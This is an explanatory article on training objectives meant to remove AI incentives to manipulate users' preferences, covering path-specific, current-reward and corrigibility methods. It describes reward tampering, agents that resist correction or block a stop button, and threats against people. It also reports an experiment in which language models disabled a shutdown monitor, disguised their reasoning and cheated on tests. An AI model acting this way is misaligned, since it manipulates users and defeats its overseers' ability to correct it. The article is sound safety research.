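# Objectives That Ignore Influence Through Human Preferences: Path-Specific, Current-Reward and Decoupled-Approval Methods

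## Why long-term objectives can reward changing the user

An AI system that learns from people's reactions can raise its score either by serving them better or by changing them so that they are easier to please. Path-specific, current-reward and decoupled-approval methods are proposed ways to train a system so that it gains nothing from changing people. They matter most when a system plans far ahead, because changing someone's preferences usually takes time to raise the system's score.

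In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers from states of the world; it may be a program, a learned model or a person's judgement. Training yields a policy, a rule for picking an action in every situation the system can meet. The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the rewards. With a horizon of one step, which is called myopic optimization, only the immediate reward counts. With a horizon of a hundred steps, an action that earns nothing today can still be the best one because of what it makes possible later. Developers want long horizons for this reason. A tutoring system rewarded only for the next thirty seconds would have little incentive to set a hard exercise.

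A long-term objective can reward changing the user when the state of the world includes the user's mind. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on social media feeds: "The state of the world in this case is your brain." Russell added that the system changes you in a way that makes you more predictable, and can then send you things you will click on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes much the same problem as an incentive to shift preferences towards states that are easier to satisfy.

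Most training methods assume one fixed reward function per user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, with a variable θ that stands for anything about a person that affects how he or she rates the system's behaviour: preferences, beliefs, emotions. The system's actions can move θ along with the rest of the world, and two values of θ can give the same event different ratings. Someone then has to decide whose rating counts. In a recommender that learns from clicks the decision happens by default, since each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment. The objective is then what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

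$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here H is the horizon, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and $R_{\theta_t}$ is the user's reward function at that step. The sum grows when the content suits the user better, but also when θ changes to a value that yields higher rewards.

In the paper's main example, the system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially rates this content at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once converted he rates the content at 100. Over two steps, converting him yields a total reward of 0, while leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and converting him remains the best policy for any longer horizon.

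Carroll and colleagues argue that adding up the ratings assumes a common scale between one self and another, which philosophers and economists dispute. This is their reply to the defence that the converted Bob really is more satisfied, so his higher ratings should count. They also construct a case in which the sum is much harder to defend. The original user rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed user rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system left them alone, but the changed user rates both options higher, so the policy with the highest sum influences the user at every step except the last.

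These are toy models with hand-picked numbers. They prove that the incentive can exist but give no evidence about how deployed systems behave. Carroll and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether real recommenders with long horizons discover such harmful strategies. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

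### Reading the incentive off a graph

Whether a system stands to gain from a change in its user is a causal question, which we can partly answer with a causal influence diagram. This is a graph of a decision problem, with a decision node for what the system chooses, utility nodes for the scores that training maximizes, and ordinary nodes for everything else in the model. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. An arrow into the decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

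*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes such a diagram for a recommender that picks posts to get clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also influence the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the system to use the direct effect and leave the user's opinions alone.

To say what "use" means here, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Take a policy that is optimal for the given score. Now imagine that the system could make a separate choice, d, that acts only on some variable X, while its real decision goes on determining everything else. If that separate choice would make a difference to the expected score, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal policy π*:

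$$E_{\pi^*}\big(U_{X \leftarrow d} - U \,\big|\, o\big) \neq 0$$

E is the expected value, U is the total score, and o is what the system observes when it decides. $U_{X \leftarrow d}$ is the score that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d and nothing else about the real decision changed.

The graphical test is much simpler than the definition. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on from X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive, so a particular system with such a path may still lack it. Carey and colleagues prove that such a choice always exists when there is a path by building a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it. If there is no path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive,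 because either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score.

The path must begin at the decision. An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), in effect required only that X could affect the score. Carey and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately even if it has no way to do so. In the recommender diagram, the user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts come too late to alter those opinions, so only the clicks and the influenced opinions pass the newer test.

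A preference path is a route from action to score that runs through a change in the user's preferences. It needs an arrow from the content to the user's opinions and another from those opinions to the score. Carey and colleagues remark that designers can do little about the first arrow, since what people read affects them. The second arrow is part of the objective, which designers can rewrite.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on a short-sighted training method, applies the test to an ordinary reinforcement learning system choosing an action at one step of a long task. It finds that the system has a control incentive on every later state and every later reward. If the state includes the user's preferences, the result covers them too.

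The test has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues state. It does not measure how strong an incentive is. Applying it requires knowing the causal structure, though parts of that structure often follow from the system's design. The theorem covers a single decision, so it applies to a long interaction only if one treats the choice of a whole policy as that decision. The test also does not cover side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but the change does not raise the policy's score, there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

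"Motive to manipulate" is shorthand for an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences, and doesn't imply that the system has thoughts or plans. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention. Intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. The two share graphical criteria, so a causal diagram rules out both if it has no path from the system's actions through the user's preferences to its objective. If there is such a path, the diagram doesn't show whether any trained system has found it.

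### A reading assistant with three choices

The following example and its numbers are invented. A reading assistant acts on day 1, and on day 2 it offers the best item available that day. The user rates each day, and the assistant has three options for day 1.

A Lesson is a little tedious and earns 1 on day 1, but it gives the user the background for a better article, which earns 4 on day 2. Light reading earns 2 each day. A Hook is a sensational piece that the user does not enjoy, so it earns 0 on day 1. It also changes the user's taste, and the changed user rates day 2 at 10. With their original taste, the user would have rated the same day at 2.

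| Choice on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2, by the taste the user then has | Day 2, by the original taste | Ordinary long-term sum | Day-1 reward only | Long-term sum by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | **1** | **5** |
| Light | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Hook | 0 | 10 | 2 | **10** | 0 | 2 |

Under the ordinary long-term sum, the assistant chooses Hook, and it would do so for any day-2 rating above 5 from the changed user. Eight of Hook's ten points come through the preference path. If the assistant still chose Hook but the user had the taste that Light would have produced, the score would drop from 10 to 2. This drop satisfies the inequality in the definition above, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste.

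An objective that counts only day 1 selects Light. It removes the preference path, because changes in the user's taste can no longer affect the score. But it also removes the harmless path through the user's background knowledge, so the Lesson loses its only advantage. Judged by the user's original taste, the result is worth 4 points when 5 were available. The loss would be larger with a longer course of lessons.

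If the objective counts both days but rates them by the user's original taste, the assistant chooses Lesson. It still looks ahead, but Hook no longer earns the extra eight points. Everitt and colleagues propose nearly the same fix for their recommender. They replace actual clicks in the objective with the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This is harder than the example suggests, because the example supplies the rating that the original taste would have given to a day when the user no longer had that taste, and in practice nobody observes that rating.

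### What a longer or shorter horizon changes

If a long horizon rewards the Hook, the obvious thing to try is shortening it. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Some recommended myopic systems, others gave examples in which a single step could create the incentive, and a 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon, any combination of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

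The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult concept, or to wear down someone's resistance to an idea, a system with a horizon shorter than N can't complete the plan during training, so it never learns that the plan works. With a longer horizon, the system can learn these slower methods as well as all the quick ones.

The length of the horizon also determines whether influence is worthwhile, because changing a person takes time that the system could otherwise spend collecting reward. Bob's conversion is possible in a single step but becomes worthwhile only over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. The theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions in a finite, deterministic world. The person moves from the original reward function to the other only if the system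 takes a particular action, which it can reach, and the move is irreversible. The theorem compares the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns after the change, as the changed person rates it, with the highest average that any policy earns without the change, as the original person rates it. If the first average is higher by a fixed positive margin, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

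In the proof, the system loses reward once, when it brings the change about, and collects the margin at every step afterwards. Its total advantage therefore grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The condition does not depend on whether the person wanted to change. Suppose the reading assistant's user stayed changed and went on rating every day at 10, while the best day without the change earned 4. The theorem would apply, and even a Hook that lost hundreds of points on day 1 would earn more in total over a long enough horizon.

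The theorem relies heavily on changes to the user being irreversible, which limits how well it applies outside the model. Real tastes drift back, and a change that the system must keep working to maintain might never bring enough extra reward to be worth making. The theorem's condition is also sufficient but not necessary, and how long the horizon must be depends on the case. Carroll and colleagues use a broader notion of incentive than the graphical one. They say an incentive exists whenever all optimal policies lead preferences to develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing, and this includes side effects. Still, the condition is an ordinary one, since it requires only that the system can bring about some version of the user who is easier to please.

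A short horizon can also reward influence on the user, because it leaves out later harm. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender can serve news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at once, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and rewards fall from then on. A system with a horizon of one step always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it. A system that looks at least two steps ahead, and replans at each step, serves news. (If the interaction has a fixed last step, the best policy serves news until then and clickbait at that step, when there are no later rewards to lose.) According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests succeeded.

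One step can also be enough to create the preference path, because people read a post before deciding whether to "like" it, as Ward and colleagues point out. The post can therefore affect the reader's mood before they rate it. Ward and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger over longer interactions.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent changes to users that bring the system no benefit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment, shows users more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content, and may shorten their attention spans over time. The paper reports no measurement of this effect. If it does occur, a one-step objective would not reward the damage or take it into account.

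Because the effects combine, the incentive to influence the user need not rise or fall steadily as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues build a model in which an attempt at influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. At a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. From two to five steps it is possible but not optimal, from six to fifteen it is optimal, and from sixteen onwards it is again not optimal. They also construct a case, which they admit is contrived, where influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

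The more practical difficulty is that a real system can influence users in many ways, each with its own horizon thresholds. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it possible for the system to use strategies that build addictive habits. Shortening the horizon again brings back the clickbait. A system's effective horizon is also not always obvious. As of 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video greedily, without planning over later choices, but it maximized the predicted watch time of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a system like this converges to the policy that full long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found when developers repeatedly deploy and retrain it.

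They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence the user. They then compare eight objectives that differ in whose ratings count, and find fault with each. Changing the horizon removes effects from the score according to when they arrive, but the objection to the Hook is how it raises the score, regardless of when. A path-specific objective, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) introduces, counts only the effects of an action that reach the score along chosen causal paths. The other methods in the family also try to cut the link between a changed user and a higher score. For the reading assistant, success would mean choosing the Lesson over both the Light reading and the Hook. The general question is whether a system can keep the long horizon without the incentive to manipulate.

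## Judging the future by today's reward function

The Hook scores highest under the ordinary long-term sum because the changed user rates day 2. A simple repair is current-reward-function optimization. The system still predicts what will happen over many steps, but it scores every predicted step with the reward function in force when it decides.

Write $S_t$ for the state of the world at step t and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at that step, so that $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ is the reward that this function gives to that state. Take a system that decides at step k, in a task that ends at step m. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected value of the sum on the left. Current-reward-function optimization maximizes the one on the right:

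$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ in only one subscript. With the sum on the left, the system can raise its score by changing the reward function that will apply later. Every term on the right uses $\Theta_k$, which is already set when the system acts, so no action can alter it. Both sums run to step m, so the system still earns credit for slow benefits like the Lesson's. At step k+1 it plans again with $\Theta_{k+1}$, so it adopts a new reward function as soon as there is one, although its earlier plans gave no weight to the ratings that the new function would produce.

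*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem it solves. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. According to *Gödel Machines*, the initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and the utility function, which defines what counts as useful.

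The machine can rewrite the utility function too. If it judged a rewrite by the score the new function would give, it could install one that gives everything the top score. Schmidhuber's solution is to evaluate simulated futures with the machine's current utility function, by which such a rewrite achieves nothing. The machine can still remove any part of itself if its current utility function favours the removal. His overview of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), adds that the best rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher, the component that looks for further improvements.

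Several researchers discussed the method over the following decade. Everitt and colleagues gave it its current name and worked out which incentives it removes and under what assumptions.

### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at step t is

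$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The two parameters make up the reward function, and each has its own cell on the board. When the agent steps on one of these cells, the parameter flips between −1 and +1. The user also occupies a cell. When the agent visits it, both parameters are set to the values the designers intend, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. This correction matters because the initial values reward rocks instead of diamonds.

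An ordinary optimal agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The designers expect the reward function to end up matching the intended task as long as the agent stays off the parameter cells and doesn't walk around the user. Tampering means breaking such conditions.

A current-reward-function agent gains nothing by flipping a parameter, since the new value doesn't affect its score. The user's cell is a harder case because the agent will pursue diamonds after visiting it. The agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the visit to make room for diamonds. Behaviour that reverses itself because the objective has changed is called time-inconsistent. How the agent acts toward the user depends on whether its planning accounts for this inconsistency.

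### Planning for a change of objective

A time-inconsistency-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. It works backwards from the last step, finds what it would do at each step under each reward function it might have by then, and scores the results with today's function. In the gridworld, it predicts that visiting the user would lead it to collect diamonds, which scores poorly under today's function. So it goes around the user, leaves the parameter cells alone and gathers rocks.

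The causal diagram has a path from the agent's first action to the next reward function, then to the second action, and then to a later state that the first reward function rates. The agent can therefore gain from controlling what its future self tries to do, though not from higher ratings. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would want to protect their own goals, and Everitt and colleagues point out that his argument assumes this kind of agent.

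A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if today's reward function would choose all its later actions, although those actions will actually follow later reward functions. Because it predicts the same future whether or not the user corrects it, a detour around the user would only waste steps. The user stands directly below the agent's starting cell, so the agent passes through the user's cell, is corrected, and gathers diamonds as intended.

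This agent also has no reason to seek the user out. Its success depends on the user being in the way, so if the user stood in a far corner of the board, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues state the two results under three assumptions about the reward function:

- Private: the reward function does not directly affect the state of the world. It has effects only through the agent's own actions.
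- Uninformative: knowing the reward function does not help to predict the next state, once the present state and action are known.
- State-based: the reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which reward function is then in force.

An "instrumental goal" here is a way of gaining reward by influencing something, and Everitt and colleagues rule it out with the same graphical test as for instrumental control incentives. Their Claim 2 is that under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Their Claim 3 is that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. Claim 3 doesn't need the assumption about information, because an ignoring agent plans as though its later selves would never observe the later reward functions.

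The difference matters a lot when the reward function represents a user's preferences. In another invented example, an assistant serves a user who likes cycling. Today it can show either a cycling article, which the user would rate at 2, or an essay on cooking, which the user would rate at 3. The essay would make the user prefer cooking, and from then on the assistant would serve recipes. By the user's current tastes, the recipes would rate 1 a day, while tomorrow's cycling coverage would rate 4.

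Over two days, a considering assistant expects 3 + 1 = 4 from the essay and 2 + 4 = 6 from the article. It withholds the essay, although the user would have preferred it today and might have welcomed the new interest. Such an assistant has a reason to discourage any change of mind that would redirect its later work, and over time it could lock in the user's early preferences. An ignoring assistant expects to keep serving cycling coverage either way, so it expects 3 + 4 = 7 from the essay and 6 from the article, and it shows the essay.

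The ignoring assistant's forecast is false, because tomorrow it will serve recipes. It is indifferent to the change of mind only because it plans as if the change won't affect what it does. Such plans can waste effort, as when an agent pushes rocks into place and then has to remove them.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For an assistant that serves people, letting the user change it seems much more important, because people often change their minds. The ignoring agent can also be simpler to build, because it doesn't have to predict future reward functions. But its objective describes a hypothetical future, which may restrict how developers can train it.

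Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action that looks best, may naturally be time-inconsistency-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally be time-inconsistency-considering. A developer could therefore build an agent that resists correction without intending to.

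### Counterfactual planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) reaches a design much like the ignoring agent by drawing two diagrams of one system. One shows the learning world, the environment in which the system acts and gathers data. The other shows the planning world, the model in which it works out the best action, which it then performs in the learning world. Designers usually try to make the planning world as accurate as possible, but in counterfactual planning they deliberately make it inaccurate in some respect. For example, they can make the system myopic by using a planning world that stops after a few steps.

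Holtman's main case is an agent with an input terminal, through which people can send it an improved reward function while it runs. Suppose the terminal currently holds a function that counts new paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its actuators to type in a new function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step whatever happens. If each step's reward is computed with the function the terminal holds at that step, making paperclips gives a reward of 10 now and at most 10 at the next step, while typing gives 0 now and $10^{10000}$ at the next step. For a reward that large, the agent would start a fight with the people around the terminal even with only a 1% chance of winning.

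In the safer version of the planning world, Holtman redraws the arrows so that every reward depends on the signal the terminal holds at the start of the plan, which freezes the reward function. Holtman also deletes the arrows from later signals to later planned actions, so the planner ignores the effect of updates on its own later choices. The typed-in function now adds nothing to the second step's reward, while the 10 paperclips still count toward the first step's, so the agent makes paperclips. In the learning world, the agent reads the terminal again at every step, so an update from its users takes effect in the next plan.

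Holtman calls the agent indifferent to the terminal's signal, meaning that overwriting the signal in the planning world with any value would not change the expected score. Holtman had earlier achieved the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to the reward function, but that construction needed dense proofs. In the redrawn diagram, the indifference is visible because no path leads from the later signals to any reward.

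The agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal. The terminal is also a physical object, and the agent could take it apart for spare parts or scrap metal to make more paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of parts and metal. This helps only while the agent's learned model reflects the arrangement correctly.

### Goals that accept updates

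*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to get the same willingness to accept changes without a false model of the future. Hudson objects that the interruptible agents of Orseau and Armstrong (2016), from which Everitt and colleagues took the idea of ignoring time-inconsistency, work only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the signals that shut it down. He finds a similar problem in Holtman's earlier balancing term.

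A goal is corrigible, in Hudson's sense, if it gives the agent no reason to avoid updates that people send through designated channels. The transformation turns an ordinary goal G into a corrigible one. It first attaches a choice to every action: the agent can accept or refuse any update that arrives while the action is under way. Refusing costs nothing, so even an agent that wanted to keep its goal would have no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in some other way. The reward for an action is then the long-run value that the original goal would assign to it if the agent refused updates, and the agent receives this reward even when it accepts them. A small bonus δ for accepting settles the choice:

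$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the same action with updates refused and accepted, respectively, and $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the predicted long-run reward under G from taking the action in state s and refusing updates. The last term is δ if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest $R_C$ and ignores later values of $R_C$. This optimization is myopic, but the agent can still choose actions whose benefits come later because $Q_G$ is a long-run prediction.

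Hudson describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, but can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Under the original goal, going straight ahead and refusing shutdown scores highest, the detour scores lower because it takes time, and going straight ahead and accepting shutdown scores lowest. Under the transformed goal, going straight ahead and accepting shutdown scores δ more than going straight ahead and refusing, and both score higher than the detour if δ is smaller than the value of the lost time. The agent therefore goes straight ahead and accepts shutdown if asked.

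The main theorem covers every goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. For these goals, the transformed goal is corrigible, and until the first request for an update, the agent does as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. The performance claim assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to the goal behind them. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would score higher by the original goal if that goal were sure to persist through updates. The transformed goal does not strictly discourage blocking updates in ways that involve no loss to the agent. The people who build the update channel therefore need to ensure that disrupting it causes the agent at least a small loss.

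Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In one, based on the shutdown example, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, an agent could pick ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. There, giving the agent a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, but the agent would often ignore ripe fruit next to it to pursue supervised fruit and get updated. The same danger would apply to an assistant given a bonus whenever its user changed their mind.

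In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the test cases, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about 90% of cases, as expected, because the method preserves the original goal and removes only the resistance to correction.

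These figures show that models can follow a description of such a goal, but not what training on it would produce, which Hudson leaves to further work. The experiment also had no condition in which the prompt simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from this particular goal.

### When the reward function is a person's preferences

All these designs protect a reward function that is separate from the rest of the world, such as two numbers on a board or a signal from a terminal. When $\Theta_t$ instead represents a user's preferences, which are not separate in this way, all three assumptions behind Claims 2 and 3 become doubtful.

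People care about what they will want in the future. A smoker, for example, may wish to lose the taste for cigarettes. If the frozen reward function includes such wishes, it rates future preferences directly and is not state-based. People's preferences also carry information, because they often reflect what people have learned about the world. The privacy assumption fails most plainly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. With a human user, the assumption fails even without such a special case, because people act on their preferences all the time.

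Suppose the frozen reward function gives 10 points if the user renews a subscription and 0 otherwise. The user will renew with probability 0.5, but the system can raise this to 0.9 by creating a craving for the service. Doing so raises its expected score from 0.5 × 10 = 5 to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Freezing the reward function makes no difference, because a renewal was already worth 10 points before the system created the craving.

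A user's preferences can affect the score both by determining how the user rates an outcome and by influencing which outcome occurs. Replacing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$ removes only the first effect. A path still runs from the system's action through the user's preferences and then the user's behaviour to the score. By the graphical test, the diagram still admits an instrumental control incentive on the preferences, and with these numbers the system does have that incentive. This doesn't contradict Claim 3, which assumes that the path is absent.

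The reward function could instead measure how much the user enjoys the content by today's taste, rather than reward renewals. That would help, but changing the user's preferences could still raise the score. A user with a craving opens the app more often and reads more, which raises the total if today's taste rates most of the articles above zero. The same thing can happen wherever the score depends on something the user will later choose to do.

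Holtman describes a more extreme example. An agent that ignores its stop button when planning has no direct reason to block it. But the agent might threaten people to make them help produce paperclips, and it could predict from its model of those people that the threat will work better if they can't reach the button. This gives it an indirect reason to block the button. Hudson's transformation also leaves the incentive to create a craving in place. The transformed goal favours the same actions as the original goal, apart from accepting updates, so if the original goal rewards creating a craving, the transformed goal does too.

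The gain disappears if the system also holds preferences fixed when it predicts behaviour. It then calculates the chance of renewal from the preferences the user has today, which gives 0.5 with or without the craving. Both options then score 5, and creating the craving is the worse choice if it loses any reward along the way.

This method requires another false prediction, since a user with the craving really would renew nine times out of ten. A planner that is wrong about people in one respect may go wrong in others. Holtman describes simulations in which the designer has disconnected the input terminal in the planning world, and the people there end up physically attacking the agent. These attacks have complicated and counter-intuitive effects on what the agent does in the learning world.

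A system that holds preferences fixed in both places could still mislead the user. Everitt and colleagues separately discuss agents that leave the reward function alone but falsify the information that reaches it. In their gridworld version, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds over its own camera. Similarly, a system could give a human user a false belief that makes a bad outcome look good. Today's preferences will rate that outcome highly if the system uses them to judge only how it looks. Everitt and colleagues propose other remedies, such as basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, which designers can combine with current-reward-function optimization.

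### Frozen preference models

A designer who wants to judge future situations by a user's current preferences has to use a fixed model of those preferences, because nobody can observe how the user's old preferences would rate a new situation.

The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* works this way. It is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Because a click is both something the user does and the unit of reward, this one model holds preferences fixed both when predicting behaviour and when rating it. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, which it can do by choosing posts that suit the original user.

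The guarantee depends on what the model has learned. If its training data come from people who have already read a long series of posts, their clicks reflect the influence of those posts, and the model will predict the clicks of an influenced user. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the recommender offered that post on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent of each other, or one trained on data in which each user saw a single post.

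These methods keep the influence of earlier posts out of the data, but they can't remove a post's influence on the reactions it gets, such as likes.

They also remove the benefit of looking ahead. The Lesson is worth choosing because it makes a later article more rewarding, but a model that treats items as independent predicts the same rating for that article whether or not the user has had the Lesson. This removes the Lesson's only advantage. Despite its long horizon, the assistant chooses Light reading, as it would if it counted only the first day.

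A richer model could take the user's reading history as an input and so recognize that the Lesson has prepared them for the article. But reading history is also evidence of changed taste. If the model has learned that people who have read a lot of sensational items click on more of them, the recommender can raise its predicted clicks by building up such a history, even though nobody has altered the model's parameters since training. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, as reading history does for taste here.

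A designer must also decide which preferences to freeze. Today's are the obvious choice, but Everitt and colleagues also describe a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the system had followed a safe default policy. Whichever preferences the designer picks, the model can value the Lesson correctly only if it represents the user's knowledge and taste as separate variables, so that knowledge can change while taste stays fixed.

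## An objective with the preference path removed

Current-reward-function optimization holds the reward function fixed when computing the score. A path-specific objective instead restricts which causal paths count toward the score. It includes what a lesson achieves by adding to the user's knowledge, but excludes what a sensational article achieves by changing the user's taste. The tools for separating these paths come from causal inference in statistics.

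### Splitting an effect by route

Doctors might suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk by one route and lower it by another. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the effect along each route so that the two can be measured separately.

Write $Y_x$ for the value that an outcome Y would take if someone set the treatment X to x. The total effect of moving from a reference treatment x* to x is $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$. To isolate the direct effect, we have to stop the treatment from changing the variable in between, Z, which here is pregnancy. One way is to hold Z at the same chosen value for everyone, which gives the controlled direct effect. The other is to hold Z, for each person, at whatever value it would have had under x*. This gives the natural direct effect:

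$$\text{NDE} = E\big(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\big) - E\big(Y_{x^*}\big)$$

The term $Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}$ is a nested counterfactual. It is the value Y would take if the person received treatment x but Z kept the value it would have had under the reference treatment $x^*$.

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If we make the patient take aspirin whether treated or not, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect is positive.

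For the natural indirect effect, we leave the treatment at x* and give Z the value that x would have produced:

$$\text{NIE} = E\big(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big) - E\big(Y_{x^*}\big)$$

In the reading assistant example, Light reading is the reference, the Hook is the action and the user's taste is Z. The Hook's total effect is 10 − 4 = 6. If the user had the taste that Light would have produced, the Hook would earn 2, so its direct effect is 2 − 4 = −2. If the user read the Light item but had the taste that the Hook would have produced, they would rate day 2 at 10. The sum would then be 12, so the indirect effect is 12 − 4 = 8. The Hook's total effect is positive only because the Hook changes the user's taste.

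The two parts add up to the total here because the change in taste adds eight points whichever item the user read. They may not add up when the treatment and the variable in between interact. Pearl shows that the total effect then equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*.

Everitt and colleagues note that their instrumental control incentive on a variable is a natural indirect effect through that variable, present under every optimal policy. An objective that excludes the indirect effect through taste therefore also removes the incentive to control taste.

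The law already permits some causal routes and forbids others. In Pearl's example of hiring discrimination, the defendant must show that an applicant's sex did not directly influence the decision, though it may have had an effect through the applicant's qualifications. The complaint against the Hook is likewise about the route by which the score rises.

Longer routes need a more general definition. Suppose X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y, and we want only the effect carried along the route X → Z → W → Y. We can't hold Z or W constant, because both must change for the effect to travel along that route. Pearl instead changes the inputs to each equation separately:

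$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z,\,x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*,\,w)$$

Here z* is the value Z would have had under x*. The equation for W uses the new z but keeps x*, and the equation for Y uses the new w but keeps z*. The path-specific effect is the resulting y minus the outcome under x*. In general, one chooses which arrows to keep, and for each removed arrow, the equation it pointed to uses the value that input would have had under the reference treatment.

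The definition needs a reference treatment. Weinberger explains in *Path-Specific Effects* that we can't say definitely what a treatment would do if it had no influence on the intermediate variable, because nothing would then determine that variable's value. But we can ask what a particular change in treatment would do if only the path that bypasses the variable transmitted it. The variable then behaves as if the treatment had not changed. For the same reason, a path-specific objective for an AI system has to name a default action.

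### Ignoring a channel

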